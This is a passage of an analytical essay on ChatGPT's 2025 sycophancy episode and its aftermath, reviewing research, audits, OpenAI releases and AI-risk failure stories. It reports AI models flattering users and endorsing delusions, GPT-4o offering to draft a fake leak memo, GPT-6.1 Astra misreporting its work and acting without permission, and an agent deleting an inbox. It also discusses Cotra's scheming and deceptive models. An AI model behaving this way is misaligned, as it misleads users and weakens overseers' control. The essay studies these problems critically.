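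Memory can increase inappropriate agreement even without further training. The same researchers gave 14 finished models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The user profile's effect was smaller when a long conversation separated it from the message.

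After the April update, OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. These results suggest that it can, at least with detailed profiles of invented users. Since the update also changed memory, some of the flattery users saw may have come from information ChatGPT had stored about them. OpenAI would not have detected that part with an ablation that removed only the thumbs signal, unless it ran the ablation both with and without memory.

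### How much applies to GPT-4o

Training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest. Llama's social media posts won more support while containing less disinformation, though the audience was simulated. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, by more than 5 points each, but the preference data didn't come from the models' own users. At Meta, needless refusals, which users can readily notice, fell from over 20% of the characters' replies to under 5%, but this result came without a sycophancy score. None of the studies shows real users' clicks improving a model and also confirms with a test that its sycophancy stayed the same.

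Meta's heart experiment is the best guide to the April update because it used a large model and real users' reactions, and it kept rewards for helpfulness and safety in place, as OpenAI did. It suggests that a modest weight on approval is enough to make a model noticeably more effusive, so the thumbs signal could plausibly have produced much of HH's gushing tone by itself. The evidence that the signal could have made GPT-4o endorse bad decisions is less direct, coming mainly from small models with simulated users and from Chatbot Arena votes that none of these studies used for training.

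The live studies are weakest on whether users were better off. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. A 10-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes anyone stay, because cheerful people might both give more hearts and keep using the chatbot. Staying also doesn't show that the advice was good. The A/B tests of Meta's characters lasted only seven days, too short for most bad advice to become apparent.

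## Studies of users: what people rate highly and what it does to them

The April update is a proxy failure only if people approve of answers that leave them worse off. If people mostly like the answers that help them, thumbs-up clicks are a decent target and OpenAI just handled them badly. Several groups of researchers have tested which is true by giving people flattering chatbots and recording what they thought of the chatbots and what happened afterwards.

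### Advice about quarrels

The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' behaviour as justified and others' as unjustified.

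The table shows how far the flattered participants' average answers differed from those of the criticised participants, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the response | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
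| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also said they were more likely to come back for advice, and test users of HH, the April model, did come back more. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered ones. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

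The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery alone. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", and no company would release such a chatbot as the alternative to a flattering one. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned, and some of the difference in apologies may come from condemnation making people more willing to apologise. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live experiment, nobody established who was at fault in the original quarrels, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have done anything wrong.

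### Three weeks with a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a study of 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A control group had no conversations. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by using a second pass to remove any validating language from GPT-4o's replies.

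People who used the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives lower, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people, and their general well-being was no worse. So the harm was small, and the researchers had listed the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory. Their analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because participants came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

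Kelsey Piper had guessed that users come to hate constant flattery, but these participants showed no sign of it. They kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful for all three weeks, and felt increasingly understood by it. This is discouraging for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, since a company could have run the same test and still chosen the sycophantic model. However, HH was probably much cruder than the researchers' chatbot, and people may tire of gushing praise sooner than of steady agreement.

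In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People can apparently prefer a chatbot without believing it advises them better, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they believe it.

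### Whether people notice

Wrong answers are often easier to detect in programming than in advice about a friendship, because code can be tested. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair faulty code for training simple machine-learning models. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the same time, on a different task, with one that corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing every planted error. With the sycophantic one, they achieved about 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

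Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. In interviews, 17 of the 24 students failed to identify the sycophancy, and 12 of those 17 noticed no difference between the chatbots. Several students blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. A user who reasons like this has no reason to click thumbs-down, even after the code has failed.

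The study was small, and another model, which had seen the solutions, told both chatbots what each student had misunderstood. This helped the correcting chatbot, but ordinary chatbots often lack that information, so making ChatGPT less sycophantic may improve performance by less than the gap found in the study. The ratings are more informative because they show that people can do much worse with one chatbot and still find it about equally helpful.

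Other users notice the sycophancy, and many object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, found people complaining that feedback becomes meaningless if the chatbot will validate any position. One user had been "deeply convinced that my project would be successful" because of ChatGPT's flattery. Others, including a mental health professional, defended its affirming style. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so we can't tell from these posts how many others haven't.

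*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that users don't want ever more flattery. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then consulted a chatbot before choosing. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone, and they did better on questions with right answers. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

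Some participants used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It did less to moderate their choices, and they found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter users about as much as users like.

These results differ from those of the experiments on quarrels partly because people were asking about different things. Few people take much pride in how they would divide an imaginary portfolio, but someone describing a quarrel with his sister wants to hear that he behaved well. The experiments also compared different kinds of responses, and people may prefer agreement to condemnation but moderate agreement to gushing. If so, HH's success in OpenAI's A/B test needs further explanation. Perhaps the test users asked about themselves more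 than Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did, or liked HH's other improvements enough to put up with the praise.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery did little damage in their experiment because users who know roughly how much a chatbot flatters can discount its praise and still learn from the rest of its answer. Flattery would then mislead users mainly when there is more of it than they are used to, so a sudden increase like HH would be more dangerous than a steady level of sycophancy, at least until people adjust.

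### The heaviest users

Before HH existed, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied users' well-being in a four-week trial of ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, with more signs of compulsive use.

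A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), divided participants into ten groups by total time spent using ChatGPT and found the clearest losses among the heaviest users. Most participants used it for little more than the required five minutes a day, while one averaged nearly 28.

Neither paper shows that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for company. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. There was also no group without a chatbot. The average participant became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

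The trial didn't vary sycophancy either. The closest condition was the engaging voice, which was more responsive and expressive. Among people who used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, those with this voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those using text. But this comparison leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking, and they did spend longer with it, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The result is therefore only limited evidence against the idea that a more appealing personality harms people.

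In November 2024, OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users, some of them among the heaviest users of its voice mode. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Phang and colleagues then used automated classifiers to look for signs such as affection or dependence in heavy users' conversations. Most of these users rarely or never showed a given sign, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. An A/B test that compares averages could easily miss a change that harmed only people like these.

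*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other humans. This study, too, was observational, nearly two-thirds of the original participants dropped out, and people use Character.AI for company far more than they use ChatGPT that way. Still, the result suggests that the pattern in the OpenAI trial isn't confined to a single month.

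### Real clicks and real conversations

The evidence closest to the thumbs signal comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Some later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

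Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher than average share of thumbs-up clicks. Anthropic also tested a preference model that it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. So a company can't assume that its other reward signals will cancel out the bias in users' clicks.

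The subject matter of the conversations could also explain the result. Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and people may click thumbs-up more often in personal conversations of every kind. A fairer test would compare two answers to the same request. The researchers also measured the potential for harm and only occasionally saw actual harm, and they acknowledge that some users may want to defer to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But at a rate only slightly below that, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day could produce tens of thousands of such cases daily.

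In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied people who had already come to harm. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of whom came from a support group, whose conversations showed signs of delusion. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient. The researchers used an AI model for most of the labelling and classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic (the paper also gives the figure as more than 80%). In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas.

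The headline percentage needs some care because Moore and colleagues count as sycophantic any message that summarises what the user has said to show understanding, which chatbots also do in healthy conversations. They also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. The figure for grand significance is more informative, because a chatbot seems unlikely to call a user's work historic in more than a third of its replies during an ordinary task such as fixing a spreadsheet.

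These users had exchanged more than 20,000 messages each, on average, so judged by usage they would look like ChatGPT's most satisfied customers. Conversations went on longer after the chatbot told users how significant they were, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. It isn't clear which came first, since people already absorbed in a conversation may invite such messages. Either way, a company that selects models by how much people use them would reward a pattern that is common in these logs.

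*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires to spiral into a false belief. Making the chatbot hallucinate less doesn't solve the problem, presumably because it can still mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic, theorizing that users discount the flattery they expect. Both accounts could hold in different settings, since a slight failure to discount might hardly affect one decision about a portfolio but could build up over thousands of messages.

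A more accurate chatbot might not be safe either. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how AI-associated delusions might arise, suggests that feeling understood can itself make people uncritical, whatever the chatbot agrees with. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people chose the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, rather than because of its advice.

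### Crisis reports and lawsuits

In November 2025, The New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. The same month, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs' allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

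HH can explain very little of this, because it was live for only a few days and the spirals Moore and colleagues describe often ran for months. The puzzling emails from users that first alerted OpenAI's leaders also arrived before HH was released. About 81% of the chats in Moore and colleagues' logs were with GPT-4o, but that name covers every version from May 2024 onwards. Another 12% were with GPT-5, which also showed sycophancy and endorsed delusions, although OpenAI released it more than three months after withdrawing HH. Blaming HH for a particular crisis would require conversations dated to the few days in April when it was live. The Reddit user who said ChatGPT was proud of them for stopping their medication may be such a case, but nobody has reported what happened to that person afterwards.

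HH might still have triggered a crisis in someone who was already in trouble. But the crises are better evidence about GPT-4o in general, including the version OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH, than about HH itself.

These cases are also weak evidence of how often ChatGPT causes such crises. Among its hundreds of millions of users, many would have become seriously ill that year even without using a chatbot, and some of them would have talked to ChatGPT while it was happening. On the other hand, reporters hear only from people who come forward, so they may miss other cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes, which doesn't depend on anyone contacting a newspaper, that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The chat logs also record what the chatbots wrote, and telling a deluded person that his discovery will be worth billions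 is wrong even if he would have fallen ill anyway.

### Looking for a better measure

Ratings collected later would catch more bad advice than clicks do, but they wouldn't help with the students who blamed their own questions, or with people who never see a better answer. They would also still come only from users. When a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the conversation.

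More specific questions might work better than a request for a thumbs-up, and one like "Did this give you an idea you hadn't considered?" is nearly as quick to answer. In Bo and colleagues' study, the correcting chatbot scored significantly higher on three of the eight questions: whether it had helped students consider alternative ideas, whether they thought the code had improved, and whether they had felt mentally engaged. But this evidence is slight, because with eight questions and only 24 students, differences of this size could partly be chance.

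Asking whether the advice was objective looks less promising. In the experiments on quarrels, people described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. But after Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had tried all three chatbots, those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People may be able to recognise objectivity only when they can compare answers, which would be a reason to show them answers side by side and ask which was more objective instead of which they preferred.

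OpenAI could also use Conlon and Schwardmann's method in its A/B tests. Some test users, with their consent, would report which way they were leaning before asking for advice and what they decided afterwards. If a candidate model left people much closer to their starting positions than the current one did, OpenAI would have reason to investigate. The result wouldn't prove harm, because people's first instincts are often right.

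No one has yet shown that any of these measures predicts whether people are better off a year later. Each would also be safer for testing a model than for training it. A model trained to make people say they had considered new ideas could learn to raise its scores by adding irrelevant alternatives to every answer.

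## Later releases: did the correction last?

On 8 May 2025, six days after OpenAI's longer postmortem, Steven Adler published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. He had led the OpenAI team that tested for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could persuade users to vote a certain way. He feared that preventing AI misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage".

There were good reasons to doubt that the correction would last. The rollback restored an older version, GG, that also flattered people, and it did not change how OpenAI trained its models. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Adler had also warned that a company might only teach its model to flatter less obviously. In that case, a drop in complaints would be poor evidence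 that the problem was fixed. Comparing how GPT-4o and its successors respond to the same prompts provides better evidence, and outsiders could do this from August.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

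In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The first is an ordinary complaint about losing a tool overnight. The second is harder to assess, because some of what people called warmth was probably the validation that GPT-5 had cut back. OpenAI didn't make GPT-4o the default again, so most people kept the less flattering model, but those who went back to GPT-4o were presumably the people most attached to it.

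OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This understates how many people liked it, because free users couldn't choose it and subscribers had to pick it over the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* gives 800 million as the last official count of weekly users. 0.1% of that is 800,000 people, though fewer people would use ChatGPT on any one day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that developers could still use the model in their own products.

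OpenAI gave low use as one reason for retiring GPT-4o. It also said that feedback from the model's fans had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought changes in personality, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI retired GPT-4o because it thought the new models now offered enough of what those fans had missed, not because it had decided they shouldn't have it.

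That needn't mean the flattery came back, since a model can be warm and still tell a user that his plan won't work. To find out, someone would have to run the same sycophancy test on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and OpenAI gave no such scores in its notice. It did promise further work on "overly cautious or preachy responses". Users notice preachiness at once and complain about it, but they often don't realize when a chatbot has wrongly agreed with them. A company that responds to complaints will therefore tend to make its models more agreeable, even if it never trains them on user ratings.

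### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI measured sycophancy when it tested GPT-5 on live users, a measurement it had not made for the April update. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a website that collects benchmark results, lists preliminary falls in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, presumably compared with GPT-4o. These figures are relative, so they could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because only OpenAI can run an A/B test on ChatGPT.

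Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held the same kinds of conversation with both models in October 2025. They used 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand to test the chatbot that people use. Researchers nearly always test models through the API, which lets software send prompts automatically.

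Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-5 showed about two-thirds less harmful behaviour per reply than GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a similar drop, but it measured only sycophancy, and in ordinary use.

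In one example of the behavior the graders were counting, a simulated user was suspicious about vaccine labels, and GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about them. After drafting it, GPT-4o said the memo "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and offered to write a fake official denial to go with it.

GPT-5 was better, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5 doing less harm, since its helpful behaviour had increased only slightly. It was still far from the "firm sounding board" that OpenAI's rules call for. GPT-5's average score for escalating the emotional or narrative stakes was only 0.28 per reply, but the standard deviation across conversations was 0.44, which means that a few went much worse than the rest.

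The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so more and more often until near the end of the conversation. GPT-5's pattern is much safer for someone who gets worse during the conversation, and a test that scored only single replies would not have shown the difference.

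The study covers only 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the two human graders' overall scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52. The main results held whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used. The conversations took place in temporary chats, which kept ChatGPT's memory out of the test, and lasted 20 turns, while some real delusional spirals run to thousands of messages. By October, outsiders could test only the GPT-4o that OpenAI still offered, so the study doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with HH, the withdrawn April update.

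Other evaluators reached similar conclusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its study of heavy users found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

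### Why one audit isn't enough

Kirgis and colleagues also ran their conversations through the API, where GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better than in ChatGPT. An auditor who used only the API would therefore have found a much bigger improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 than ChatGPT users got. OpenAI describes the two API models as the way to evaluate what runs in ChatGPT.

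The test date mattered even more. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5's API replies to the same 14 openings contained roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. GPT-4o's results hardly changed.

Kirgis and colleagues treat this as a warning about companies that change their models without saying so. But the change may not have been entirely secret. In an October addendum to its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the update it launched on 3 October. If that update caused the reversal, OpenAI kept improving GPT-5 after its release, and people who used it in August had a considerably worse model than the one the researchers graded in October. A later update could make the model worse just as quickly, so a good audit result for one version is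 weak evidence about the next.

### The tests OpenAI added

OpenAI's release process began to cover emotional reliance within about six months of the April update. The October addendum introduced tests for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In November 2025, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1 made tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania part of the company's regular review before release. By May 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI was using simulated users to test models in long conversations, the setting in which Vasan had found GPT-5 weakest.

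These tests mostly measure something narrower than sycophancy. OpenAI's main score in the October tests is the share of replies that don't break its policies. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's mental health and reliance measures cover only policy violations, and he saw no improvement on them in GPT-5.5. A model that tells an amateur novelist that her dull first draft is a masterpiece would pass these tests, because it breaks no policy on psychosis or dependence, but this is the behavior people complained about in April.

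Newer OpenAI models still flatter people in some kinds of conversation. GPT-5.4, for example, gives excessive praise on moral questions. Tom's Guide's *Claude Opus 4.8 just proved AI is finally growing a backbone* compared GPT-5.5 Instant with an Anthropic model on seven prompts and declared the Anthropic model the clear winner. Seven prompts and one journalist's verdict are weak evidence, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

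Sycophancy has been hard to eliminate even for Anthropic, which had a test for it in 2022. In 2026 the company reported, in results quoted by Willison, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates are not comparable with GPT-5's score of nearly one instance per reply, because Kirgis and colleagues chose openings that were likely to provoke bad behaviour and counted every instance.

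The differences between subjects are more useful than the comparison between companies. Claude's overall rate of sycophancy was 9%, but the rate was highest on subjects where there is seldom a right answer to check and where Claude usually hears only the user's side.

### Usage becomes urgent again

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees who said he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

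Turley treated the reception of the safer model as a commercial emergency, and his measure of success was close to the one on which HH had beaten its rivals. In the reported message, however, he did not ask anyone to make ChatGPT more flattering, and OpenAI could have tried to gain 5% with faster answers or better search. That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

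Altman went further in early December, when he declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT, which he wanted them to improve through "better use of user signals".

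The reporters explain that "user signals" includes one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluators' judgements. They write that relying on this feedback had helped to make GPT-4o so sycophantic, but had also significantly raised the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards. They say Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits.

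This memo is the best public evidence of what OpenAI did about clicks after the April update, and it suggests that the company planned to use them more. That is consistent with its two postmortems, in which OpenAI never promised to stop training on clicks. But the memo is now a year old, and it doesn't show how much weight clicks had in training GPT-6.

Altman's position is consistent. If OpenAI has added a reward that penalises flattery, it can give clicks more weight than it could in April 2025 without producing another model like HH. But the extra weight would also increase the reward for any flattery the penalty misses, such as quietly taking the user's side in a quarrel.

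Early in 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Decoder. Nobody outside the company knows whether user signals contributed to that growth, and new models and features may explain all of it.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public test of OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour came on 28 September 2026, when the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, from October (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

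OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety faults unrelated to flattery. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. However, it was less likely to give up on difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding laziness.

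OpenAI's release process has improved. Before the April update, the company had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but here a poor result helped stop a launch that was only weeks away. OpenAI also compared the new model with its predecessor, which is the right way to catch a decline from one release to the next.

But withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than the one OpenAI faced over HH. Jain could point to two evaluations on which the model had done worse, whereas in April 2025 the Model Behavior team had only its own judgement to set against good scores. Customers would also hate Astra's faults. People use these models to operate their computers, and Pearl mentions an AI agent that deleted a researcher's entire inbox without permission. Withholding the model served OpenAI's commercial interests and followed its safety rules, so the decision didn't require much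 concern for users' long-term interests.

A/B tests and staff judgment conflict when a model is flattering, because users may prefer it and come back more often. OpenAI's May 2025 promise was meant for that situation, where it would have to hold back a model that had won its A/B test because some staff thought it flattered people too much. No such case is public, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since OpenAI builds many candidates for each update and has no reason to announce the ones it rejects.

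## Does the episode match the gradual failure stories?

Six years before the April update, Paul Christiano described how people might lose control of their future simply because AI systems got better at producing what people can measure. He had worked at OpenAI and helped develop RLHF, the family of methods that includes training on the thumbs signal.

### What the stories predict

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone trying to persuade him can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between the two tasks because it can search through far more strategies than people can, but only for goals that can be scored.

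Christiano expects people to build proxies for what they care about, and expects those proxies to track the real goals less closely as optimisation grows stronger. For example, police forces might eventually reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security by suppressing the complaints and hiding their own failures. In his account, people notice such problems for a while, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Later the systems become too complicated to repair by reasoning about them, so people also leave the repairs to trial and error, which needs its own measurable objective. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at reform, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

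Ajeya Cotra wrote more directly about approval in a 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only tests the child can think up. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or Schemers, who behave well until they get the job and then pursue their own plans. Any of them could get top marks on the child's tests. The child represents people training a model more capable than they are.

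The models Cotra calls Sycophants do worse things than flatter. A model trained on customers' approval to give financial advice might put their money into a Ponzi scheme because the returns look wonderful. If people find out and give it lower ratings, it may become honest, or it may get better at hiding what it does. Cotra thinks it isn't clear how anyone would tell which had happened if the model were sufficiently capable.

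*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), published three months before the update, looks at society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Even if no AI system seeks power, people lose influence as AI takes over these roles, and institutions that already reward outcomes bad for people gain a more effective way of producing them.

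Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of culture comes closest to the ChatGPT episode. They note that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and they expect AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses even faster. AI can also supply affection and patience, which most people can't get enough of from each other. Society has slowly learned to be wary of spam and social media addiction, and they think it will need time to develop similar defences against charming AI.

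Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both men regard RLHF as a band-aid, because it rewards a model for scoring highly rather than for helping people. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. Christiano had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, though he told an interviewer that month that he was speaking as a private citizen.

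These writers disagree on some points, such as how far the AI systems need goals of their own. But their accounts overlap enough to give six conditions to check against the April episode:

- People optimise a system for a measurable proxy.
- The proxy parts from the goal it stood for.
- The checks on the system are proxies too, and miss the gap.
- Competition favours whoever pursues the proxy.
- Repairs remove the visible symptom and leave the cause in place.
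- Harm builds up while people's ability to correct it shrinks.

Not every account needs all six. Cotra's Sycophants, for instance, could ruin a company that had no competitors.

### Where the match is close

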